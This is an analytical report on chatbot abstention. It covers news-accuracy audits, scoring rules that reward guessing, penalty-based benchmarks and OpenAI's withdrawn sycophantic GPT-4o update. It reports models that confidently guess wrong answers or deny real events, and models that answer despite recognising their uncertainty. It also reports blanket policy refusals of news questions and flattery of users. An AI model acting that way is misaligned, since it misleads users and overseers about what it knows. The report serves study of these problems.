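A chatbot may also decline because of company policy, even when it might have had a good answer. Axios reports that in 2024 companies had trained most chatbots to decline most questions about news and politics. When the Norwegian broadcaster NRK asked Copilot about a doctor accused of abusing patients in the town of Frosta, one of Norway's biggest stories that year, Copilot replied that the topic was off-limits.

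Finally, a chatbot may refuse because the request is harmful. A third of NewsGuard's prompts are attempts to produce misinformation, and refusing to write a fake news article is a good response to them. But a refusal that doesn't explain that the claim is false meets NewsGuard's definition of a non-response. However, another NewsGuard audit, *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), presents refusal as the better result when voice assistants are asked to read out false claims. ChatGPT's voice assistant read them out 45% of the time and Gemini's 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined.

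NewsGuard's headline figures don't break down the 31% by these causes, so we don't know how many of the refusals that disappeared were honest admissions of ignorance and how many came from blanket bans on politics.

### An audit that penalizes declining

NewsGuard also publishes a "fail rate", which counts both non-responses and false claims. By this measure the chatbots improved, from 49% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. NewsGuard (2025) included both figures in its press release but wrote in a subheading that the average fail rate had doubled, when only the rate of false claims had roughly doubled.

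Under this measure, a chatbot can never improve its score by declining to answer. If it has a 20% chance of answering a question correctly, it fails 80% of the time when it answers and every time it declines. A company that wanted a good score would make its chatbot guess, although most people would rather hear "I don't know" than an answer that is usually wrong. An earlier audit, *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024), counted avoided answers as containing no misinformation.

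It can be reasonable to count non-responses as failures, because someone who asks whether a rumor is true and gets no answer may go on believing it. NewsGuard describes companies that rely on non-responses as "settling for an incomplete product". That criticism is fair when good fact-checks are available, but less so in the first hours of a story, when nobody knows what happened.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in how chatbots handle news questions. It sells testing services to AI companies, licenses its database of false claims to them, and now runs its own AI answer service. It benefits if AI companies answer news questions with better data instead of declining them, though this doesn't make its counts wrong.

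### Asking for an article the tool can't find

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) in March 2025, reports a test that is closer to an ordinary failed search. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, pasted an excerpt from each article into eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in all. They used only excerpts for which a Google search returned the original among the first three results.

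Most of the tools rarely told users when they couldn't find the article. Together they gave wrong answers to more than 60% of the queries, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

ChatGPT never declined to answer. It misidentified 134 of 200 articles and expressed doubt only 15 times, so at least 119 wrong answers came with no warning. ChatGPT was completely right on 28% of the queries and completely wrong on 57%, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

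Copilot declined more queries than it answered, but it seems to have been poor at predicting what it could find. Many publishers block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. None of the 20 publishers blocked Copilot's crawler, because Microsoft's Bing search engine uses the same one, so Copilot should have been able to reach every article. Gemini declined some excerpts just because they seemed to be about politics. Declining is useful only if a chatbot does it mainly on questions it would get wrong.

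A comparison of paid and free tools supports NewsGuard's explanation better than NewsGuard's own figures do. Perplexity Pro, at $20 a month, and Grok 3, at $40, each gave more right answers than the same company's free version. They also gave more wrong ones, mainly because they tended to give a definite answer rather than decline. The paid and free tools got the same questions in the same period, which removes two of the problems with the yearly comparison. But the tools may have differed in other ways, and the researchers ran each query only once.

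People rarely paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask where it came from, so these error rates don't measure how often chatbots are wrong about the news in general.

### The BBC's refusals fell and its scores improved

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots on more ordinary questions. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The organizers based the main questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", on what audiences search for and didn't choose them to trip up the chatbots.

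The four chatbots refused 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study. Journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the graded answers. Poor sourcing was the most common problem, and 20% of answers had significant accuracy problems.

The EBU report quotes NewsGuard's figures and takes them to mean that inaccuracy rises when chatbots try to answer everything. But its own comparison of the BBC's two rounds, six months apart, goes the other way:

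| BBC results | December 2024 | May and June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 13 | 1 |
| Answers graded | 362 | 237 |
| Answers with any significant problem | 51% | 37% |
| Answers with significant accuracy problems | 31% | 25% |

Gemini accounted for 12 of the 13 early refusals, and its accuracy also improved the most: the share of its answers with significant problems fell from 46% to 25%. This shows that a chatbot can decline less and make fewer mistakes, but not that declining less makes it more accurate. The questions and the versions of the products changed between the rounds, and 13 refusals are too few to affect the averages much.

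The study also found that chatbots were bad at expressing doubt within an answer. One of the questions they handled worst was how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, where 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. A chatbot could have expressed doubt without refusing to answer, by giving the latest count with its date and adding that the number might change. One BBC journalist complained that Gemini gave an explanation instead of "a simple and accurate 'we don't know'".

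### Chatbots did better than search results in 2026

In January 2026, chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). That summer, NewsGuard worked with the American broadcaster NPR on a test described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*. For each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. In mid-July, they put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines.

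The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that they failed to challenge a story at all in 12 of 180 replies, or 7%. Search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%. AI summaries above the search results, such as Google's AI Overviews, failed more often than the ordinary links.

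The 7% counts only complete failures, so it isn't directly comparable with NewsGuard's 28%. If three-quarters of the replies were debunks, another 18% or so were neither debunks nor complete failures but what NPR calls "muddled". Some of these would count as misinformation under NewsGuard's rules. In one, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France as reporting by the magazine *Le Point*, then mentioned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

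NPR's test was also easier because it had no "malign actor" prompts and some of the stories were seven months old, so fact-checkers had had time to respond. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack and others in which AI models rejected 93% of false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of the rest. But fact-checks don't always help. The British charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation both before and after it had written about the claims.

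The test for search engines was also lenient. A results page passed if it had one relevant link that didn't simply repeat the falsehood, even if a reader had to pick it out from several that did. NPR's result is still good evidence that a person checking a rumor would do at least as well starting with a chatbot as with a search engine.

NPR's grading is less useful for studying abstention because it had no separate grade for declining to answer. A reply such as "I can't find reliable information about this" couldn't have been graded as a debunk, because it doesn't directly challenge the story.

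### "That didn't happen"

All of NewsGuard's and NPR's questions are about false claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. An audit would have to include surprising but true stories to catch this.

In January 2026, hours after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," according to CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). Perplexity suggested that such reports probably came from misinformation.

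*Wired* blamed the knowledge cutoff, which for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024. But when the Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, it searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers concluded that the problem was more likely in how the chatbot decides when to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Perplexity told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on it.

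This is a false statement of absence. A model whose training material stops in September 2024 has no information about January 2026, so it should either search or reply "I don't know". Gemini made a similar mistake in the EBU study when it answered a question from Portugal's public broadcaster by calling it a "misconception" that NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Two had spent nine months on the space station instead of the planned eight days, after a fault in their spacecraft.

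### What the companies said about answering more

Axios reported that none of the ten companies replied when NewsGuard asked for comment on its August 2025 results. OpenAI and Microsoft replied to the Tow Center but did not address its findings. OpenAI wrote that it helps 400 million weekly users discover good content, and Microsoft wrote that it respects publishers' instructions to crawlers.

Companies have talked more about search than about declining to answer. OpenAI advertises that ChatGPT chooses when to search based on the question, and Anthropic advertises that its search tool lets Claude use information from after its knowledge cutoff. In early 2025, Gemini declined political questions with a message that it was still working on how to discuss elections and politics, which suggests that Google saw the restriction as temporary. After NPR's test, Google objected that the questions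 were "rare" and that many of the supposed failures included useful context. Microsoft responded by no longer showing AI summaries in its search engine for the failed queries that NPR had sent it.

None of these statements explains why chatbots stopped declining. Companies may have thought that web search made their answers good enough, worried that people would switch to a rival after a refusal, or wanted to stop looking evasive about politics. An audit records only the replies, which would look the same in each case. Even NewsGuard writes that the push for more responsive chatbots spread propaganda "inadvertently".

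In the Amazon and Google cases, the best evidence of motive came from internal messages that emerged in court. The equivalent for chatbots would be a company's own experiment comparing how many users came back after a refusal with how many came back after a wrong answer, along with what its managers decided in response.

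## Test scores: why language models guess, and how scoring could reward "I don't know"

NewsGuard's fail rate counts a refusal and a false claim as equally bad. Most tests that AI companies use to compare their models likewise give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this grading is a main reason language models still make things up. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In their account, the first stage of training produces false statements, and later stages fail to remove them because guessing improves test scores.

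### Why rare facts produce errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. A large model rarely makes spelling mistakes because spelling follows patterns, but there is no pattern to people's birthdays. Text that begins "She was born on" nearly always continues with a date, so a model that imitates text well will supply a date even if it has never seen the right one.

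The researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in autumn.

To show that such errors follow from the statistics of pretraining, Kalai and colleagues compared writing a statement with judging one. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and the other half are false ones picked at random. Let E be the number of possible false statements and V the number of valid ones. We can turn any language model into a judge by saying that it accepts a statement if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/E. Then

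rate of false statements written ≥ 2 × (rate of misjudged statements) − V/E − δ

Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the judging test. If the model wrongly accepts one, it writes that statement with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share. Wrongly rejecting true statements leads to the same factor of two, as long as the model is well calibrated. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements it accepts and how often they occur in the training text. Pretraining pushes this gap toward zero. For birthdays, V/E is also small, because each person has 364 wrong dates. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones will write many false ones.

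How many errors a model makes depends on how often each fact appears in its training text. The paper uses Alan Turing's method for estimating the chance that the next observation will be something new. If 5% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

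Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and found one. Better models fix mistakes like that, but no model can work out a stranger's birthday by reasoning.

Hallucinations are avoidable despite the theorem. A program that answered only from a stored list and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would imitate ordinary text poorly. The stages after pretraining, called post-training, could therefore teach a model to decline to answer where ordinary text would have given a date. The model already has some of the information it needs to do this. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence in its answers to multiple-choice questions matched how often they were right, although the match was worse afterward.

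### Why a guess beats a blank

Suppose a model has a chance p of answering a question correctly. If the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns zero. Guessing therefore scores higher on average unless the guess has no chance of being right. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, does better on average than declining.

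Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests of language models, covering science, mathematics, programming and general reasoning. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may score "I don't know" below a fair answer containing a hallucination. On some of the tests, another language model grades the answers and may mark a convincing wrong answer as correct.

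Access to the web doesn't change this calculation. When a search finds nothing useful, a guess still has some chance of being right, so a right-or-wrong test rewards it.

Companies choose between versions of a model partly by their test scores, and some training scores answers the same way. In a common method called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a program gives the model one point for each correct final answer and nothing for "I don't know". The training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

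The mathematics shows that guessing maximizes the score, but it doesn't measure how much of a real model's guessing comes from each route. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the paper, OpenAI wrote that tests don't directly cause hallucinations, but that accuracy-only leaderboards motivate developers to build models that guess. This explanation could be correct, but it also suits OpenAI, because it moves some of the blame from a company's own training choices to tests that the whole field shares.

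### Choosing the penalty

The remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. If an error costs k points, a model with a chance p of being right can expect

p − k(1 − p)

points from answering and zero from declining. Answering pays when p > k/(1 + k). If we want a model to answer only when it is more than t confident, we set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k, which gives

k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer | Penalty for a wrong answer |
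|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75% confidence, but this is a misprint, since its own formula gives 3.

A test can get the same effect without negative scores by giving one point for a right answer, t points for "I don't know" and zero for an error. Multiplying every score in the negative-scoring system by 1 − t and then adding t gives these scores. Exams for people have used both systems. Earlier versions of the American SAT took off points for wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams do too.

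Kalai and colleagues say the test should also state the threshold in its instructions, because a model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't told about. One model could then be the best at every level of caution by changing which questions it answers. They also argue that the penalties should go into the tests companies already use to compare models, because a separate hallucination test won't change much if every other test still rewards guessing.

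### Two OpenAI models, scored again

OpenAI's post compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The rows with penalties are our own calculation, in points per 100 questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |
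| Score with a penalty of 3 | −56 | −201 |

On accuracy alone, the older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher than the newer one. It answered 51 more questions in every hundred, getting two more right and 49 more wrong. Deducting more than 2/49 of a point (about 0.04) for each wrong answer would therefore put the newer model ahead. A penalty of 0.04 is equivalent to asking models to answer only when they are at least 4% confident, and few people would want an assistant less cautious than that.

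With a penalty of 3, both models do worse than a program that always replies "I don't know", which would score zero. The newer model was right on 46% of the questions it answered, far below the 75% it would need to match that program.

These scores apply a penalty to answers that both models gave without being told about one. A model told about the penalty might have answered only the questions where its confidence was highest, so the −56 doesn't predict how gpt-5-thinking-mini would do on a test with a stated penalty.

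### Telling models about the penalty isn't enough

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether models become more careful when told the penalty for a wrong answer. They gave 11 leading models questions from three tests, covering school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The instructions allowed the models to decline to answer and stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points.

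The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the questions wrong, and the size of the penalty made little difference. With a penalty of 100 points per wrong answer, a model that gets 90 questions right and 10 wrong scores −910, while one that declines every question scores zero.

A model might answer despite the penalty because it is overconfident. At a penalty of 100, it should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, and a model that wrongly believes it is 99.5% sure is following the instructions when it answers. But the researchers also found cases where models recognized their uncertainty while reasoning and answered anyway. Some of the models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now well out of date, so newer ones may respond better to the same instructions.

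### What happens when training penalizes errors

Mohamadi and colleagues then added the penalty to training. Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, gives a model one point for a right answer and zero for "I don't know", and takes away λ points for a wrong answer. This is Kalai's scoring rule with λ in place of k.

They first trained a small model on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which the solver has to work out which people always tell the truth and which always lie. Without a penalty, the model answered everything and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, its errors fell below 2%. It declined to answer about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had learned to tell them apart.

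With a larger penalty of 10, training nearly failed. About 80 steps in, the model was declining 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 it had recovered and was declining only about 10%. With a penalty of 20, it never recovered and ended up declining everything, which avoided wrong answers but made it useless.

The team repeated the experiment with a somewhat larger model and competition mathematics problems. We can use the reported results to calculate how each version would score with a penalty of 1 or 10 points per error.

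| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | almost 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
| 10 | about 63% | 2.75% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

The small penalty removed almost half of the errors and lost only one right answer in a hundred. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about 25 right answers per hundred and prevented only 3.5 more errors. That is worthwhile when an error does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not for homework help.

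A company would therefore have to decide how cautious to make its model, or train several that differ in caution. A single model that was given the penalty in its instructions adjusted to it only weakly. With several, a company can pass each declined question to a less cautious model. On the mathematics problems, this got 90% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per question.

These were small models working on problems with checkable answers. The method also worked on multiple-choice medical questions, including a set not used in training. It's harder to say whether the method works as well for open requests, such as writing a biography, because if one date is doubtful, the best reply leaves out that date and keeps the rest.

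### A leaderboard that accepts "I don't know"

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released a benchmark in November 2025 that penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, so answering raises a model's expected score only when it is more than 50% confident. At launch, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

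A year later, the leading score is 67 on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 update of the benchmark. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but the improvement is real, because the new one dropped questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on it.

The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, but bases it only on the questions a model didn't get right. The rate is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly, instead of declining or answering in part. A model that gets almost every question right can therefore have a high rate and still make few errors. We calculated the figures below marked "about" or "at most" from the published ones.

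| Model | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | v1 | 54% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | v1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | v1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | about 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | v1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium effort (Google) | v1.1 | at most about 65% | 4% | at most 64 |

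The Gemini 3 Pro figures come from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website, and the Fable 5 and 5.1 figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026).

Deducting one point for each wrong answer does little to discourage guessing, as Fable 5.1's results show. It answered more questions than Fable 5 and got about 1.8 more right and 1.8 more wrong per hundred questions, so its net score stayed the same. With any larger penalty, it would have scored lower than Fable 5.

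The size of the penalty for wrong answers could also change how the top models rank. Of every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 79 right and about 12 wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer right but only roughly one to three wrong. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 would score about 43, and Gemini would score higher as long as it got about half the questions right. A doctor checking a dose and a student preparing for a quiz could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same results.

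A low hallucination rate means little without an accuracy figure. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest rate on the new version, 8%, presumably because it declines to answer most questions.

### How much does declining count in the overall ranking?

Artificial Analysis ranks models overall by its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests. It says accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and avoiding hallucinations another 5%.

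This discourages guessing more than the two weights suggest. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 earns 6 of the 10 points for accuracy. Its hallucination rate is 50%, because it answered 20 of the 40 questions it didn't get right, so it also earns half of the other 5 points, for a total of 8.5. If it guesses on the 20 questions it declined and gets a quarter of them right, its accuracy rises to 65%. But its hallucination rate rises to 100% because it never declines, and its total falls to 6.5.

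The formula can lower a very good model's score when it answers one more question correctly. A model with 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 declined earns 10.04 points. If it correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, it earns 10.00, because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right (12 of 20 instead of 12 of 21).

The other eight tests in the index give no comparable credit for declining to answer. One of them, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, has the model state its confidence, but the score counts only right answers. A model that guesses can therefore do well overall. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 led an earlier version of the index even though its hallucination rate had risen to 50%. When AA-Omniscience was new, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability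 benchmark* noted that some models with strong overall results did badly on it because they hallucinated so much, while Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B did well.

### Google and Anthropic moved in opposite directions

The leading companies' models differ widely in how often they guess, which suggests that competition doesn't force every company to build models that guess. In November 2025, Claude models had the three lowest hallucination rates on the benchmark, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest at 28%, less than a third of the rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. By late 2026, Google had the two lowest rates, both about 4%, and Anthropic's leading models were above 50%.

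The change in questions between the two versions can't plausibly explain a fall from 88% to 4%. Google must have changed how its models behave when they don't know something, and it did so while competing for customers with Anthropic and OpenAI. A leading company can therefore resist the pressure to guess.

Anthropic's rise is harder to interpret. Its newer models answer more questions correctly, and the questions they still miss may be the ones where a wrong answer looks most convincing. Fable 5.2 gives a wrong answer to about 12% of all questions, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro a year earlier. Measured by total errors, both companies have made progress.

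The benchmark also tests models without web search or other tools. A company can train a model to decline to answer obscure questions from memory and still sell an assistant that answers nearly everything by looking things up. The results show that Google can make a model decline, but not how often users of its app see "I don't know".

### Would users leave?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that OpenAI's remedy would ruin ChatGPT (republished in Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*). Xing accepts the mathematics but argues that if ChatGPT replied "I don't know" to even 30% of questions, people used to confident answers would probably soon abandon it (also reported in Briefly's *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*). Xing also objects that a model may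 have to produce several answers and compare them to estimate its confidence, which is expensive for a service with millions of queries a day.

The first objection is a prediction about users, and its 30% figure is hypothetical. Real assistants would probably decline less often than that. Benchmarks consist of questions that models often get wrong, while people also ask for help with emails and recipes, where a model seldom lacks the knowledge it needs. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time, and OpenAI had released it before Xing's essay appeared.

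Still, the prediction has some logic. To a user who never checks answers, o4-mini looks like the better product because it answers 99% of questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answers 48%. Only a user who finds out about the errors has a reason to prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini. As with a shop that substitutes items without telling customers, hiding the failure benefits the company if few people notice, so Xing's argument is strongest for questions whose answers users can't easily check.

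The cost objection is weaker, because it applies to only some methods. Comparing several answers multiplies the computing cost, but the models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained either answer or decline in a single response, so most of the extra cost comes during training. OpenAI also argues that recognizing when an answer is likely to be wrong takes much less computation than producing a right one. In its example, a small model with no ability in Māori can easily decline a question in that language, while a model with some ability has the harder task of estimating whether it can answer correctly.

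### When the audience can't tell a hard question from a weak expert

People guess for similar reasons. In *I Don't Know*, a 2018 working paper published in a political science journal in 2020, Backus and Little modeled experts who care about their reputations. Even good experts in the model avoid admitting that they don't know, because some questions can't be answered and the audience can't tell which ones. If an economist says "nobody can predict that," listeners don't know whether that's true or the economist hasn't kept up with the subject.

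In the model, checking predictions afterward may not stop experts from guessing. Suppose a government asks whether a new policy will reduce crime, and nobody could know yet. An expert who guesses has perhaps a 50% chance of looking brilliant next year, while one who admits to not knowing may look incompetent immediately. So good experts have a reason to guess too.

Backus and Little propose checking whether the question can be answered, as well as checking the answer. If the audience can later find out that a question was unanswerable, an expert who declined to answer it looks competent, and one who answered it confidently is exposed.

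A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can make even a bad expert honest. Good experts can tell whether a yes-or-no question is answerable, and if it is, they know the answer. Bad experts know neither. Suppose half of all questions are unanswerable. A bad expert who says "I don't know" looks competent whenever the question is unanswerable, which is 50% of the time. One who guesses looks competent only when the question is answerable and the guess is right, which is 25% of the time, so admitting ignorance is the better choice. If only 20% of questions are unanswerable, a bad expert looks competent 20% of the time by admitting ignorance and 40% of the time by guessing, and so guesses. The two choices are equally good when a third of questions are unanswerable.

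This theory is about people. A language model has no reputation to protect, but the company that sells it does, and the model's users are in the position of the confused audience. When an assistant replies "I don't know", users can't tell whether nobody knows the answer or whether a competitor's model would have had it.

An assistant could help by explaining why it doesn't know an answer. If it says "No reliable source has reported a death toll yet", the user can check that against other sources, and the assistant looks better informed if it is right. If it says "I can't recall this paper's publication date", it admits a weakness but also tells the user that looking up the date will work.

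Test writers could apply the idea directly by including questions that have no answer and giving credit for identifying them. AA-Omniscience doesn't do this. Its questions have known answers, so declining to answer always means that the model lacks a fact somebody else has, and a neutral score of zero is fair.

### A research habit that companies profit from

Right-or-wrong grading began as a habit among researchers. Academics with no product to sell wrote many of the popular tests and graded them the way teachers grade exams, because a single percentage is easy to calculate and compare. A simple metric can influence a team's decisions even without commercial pressure, as the zero-result rate did at Wikimedia.

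Commercial pressure affects which test scores a company publishes, because a high place on a leaderboard is good advertising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible-AI benchmarks, though this could be because the field hasn't agreed on which ones to use. An earlier edition, quoted by Kalai and colleagues, noted that hallucination benchmarks had struggled to catch on even among researchers.

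The two causes reinforce each other. A company whose model starts declining to answer loses a little accuracy, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini, and accuracy-only leaderboards then rank it below rivals that still guess. The company would be better off if everyone's errors were penalized, but it can't change how its competitors are scored. That may be why OpenAI asked the whole field to change its scoring instead of changing only OpenAI's own.

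A new scoring rule has not consistently made models guess less, which suggests that habit is not the whole problem. The overall index has included AA-Omniscience since version 4.0, and Google's models began declining far more often in the following months, as we would expect if leaderboards drive behavior. But Anthropic's models began declining less often under the same index, and we can't tell why from either company's results. Fable 5.1 guessed more than Fable 5 without losing net score, so a company that believes its customers prefer answers can still let its models guess more without necessarily lowering their scores.

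## ChatGPT: user ratings, advertising and shopping advice

AI companies train their assistants on what users like as well as on what scores well in tests. In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings more influence over ChatGPT, then withdrew the new version within days because it had started flattering users. This is good evidence that user approval can change an assistant's behavior, but it doesn't show whether the same pressure also stops an assistant from saying "I don't know."

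### The update that flattered people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the updated model praised everything. One user jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation). Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, and in the updated model it also included validating people's doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions.

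According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores the model's responses in the later stages of training on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked good alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

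The new version did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because the users who tried it had liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

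### Return visits as a measure

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees and found that the decision also depended on how many people returned to ChatGPT each day or week, which had become an important measure by April 2025. Engineers had made many versions of the update, and one called HH did best in the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep the conversation going, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results.

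The article doesn't report how much HH increased return visits, so we can't tell how heavily the increase weighed against the testers' doubts. In its own account, OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, which fits the employees' version.

Return visits are a fairly sensible measure. Kohavi and colleagues recommended something similar for Bing because satisfied people come back, and an OpenAI spokesperson gave the *Times* much the same reason. HH shows how the measure can fail. People may return to a flattering chatbot for a few weeks before they tire of it or learn that its advice was bad, and a short test ends too early to detect this.

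OpenAI still wanted to increase daily use after it released GPT-5, a less validating model, in August 2025. Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, in an announcement that linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### From flattery to false answers

A user who gets "I don't know" as an answer may well press thumbs-down. If OpenAI trains the model on that rating, the model should say it less often. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports this, but a simple example shows why it could happen.

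Suppose that users give +1 to any answer that seems right, −1 to any answer they notice is wrong, and no rating to "I don't know". A model has a chance p of being right, and users notice a share n of its wrong answers. Its average rating for answering is

p + (1 − p)(1 − 2n)

This is below zero only if n > 1/(2(1 − p)). A model with a 30% chance of being right would get better ratings by guessing unless users caught more than 71% of its errors. Even a model that was always wrong would get better ratings by guessing if users caught fewer than half of its errors. If some users give "I don't know" a thumbs-down, users have to catch even more errors before guessing gets worse ratings than "I don't know".

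Flattery is easier for users to notice than factual errors. Within a day or two, people noticed that ChatGPT was praising bad ideas, and their complaints led to the withdrawal. A wrong date or an invented reference wouldn't cause the same outcry, because most people who receive one don't find out. So user ratings could also make ChatGPT less likely to say it doesn't know, and that harm could last longer than the flattery did.

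However, gpt-5-thinking-mini, which OpenAI released that August, declined to answer far more often than o4-mini. So OpenAI could resist whatever pressure the ratings created, at least in that model.

According to OpenAI's account, the company had previously used its pre-release hallucination tests mostly to track progress, and a bad result didn't directly block a launch. OpenAI promised to start treating hallucination and deception as reasons to stop a launch, even when users in an A/B test liked the model.

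### How raters treat a hedged answer

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are only one way people's preferences influence a model. Companies also pay people to compare pairs of responses. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict which response people will prefer, and its scores guide the assistant's training. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

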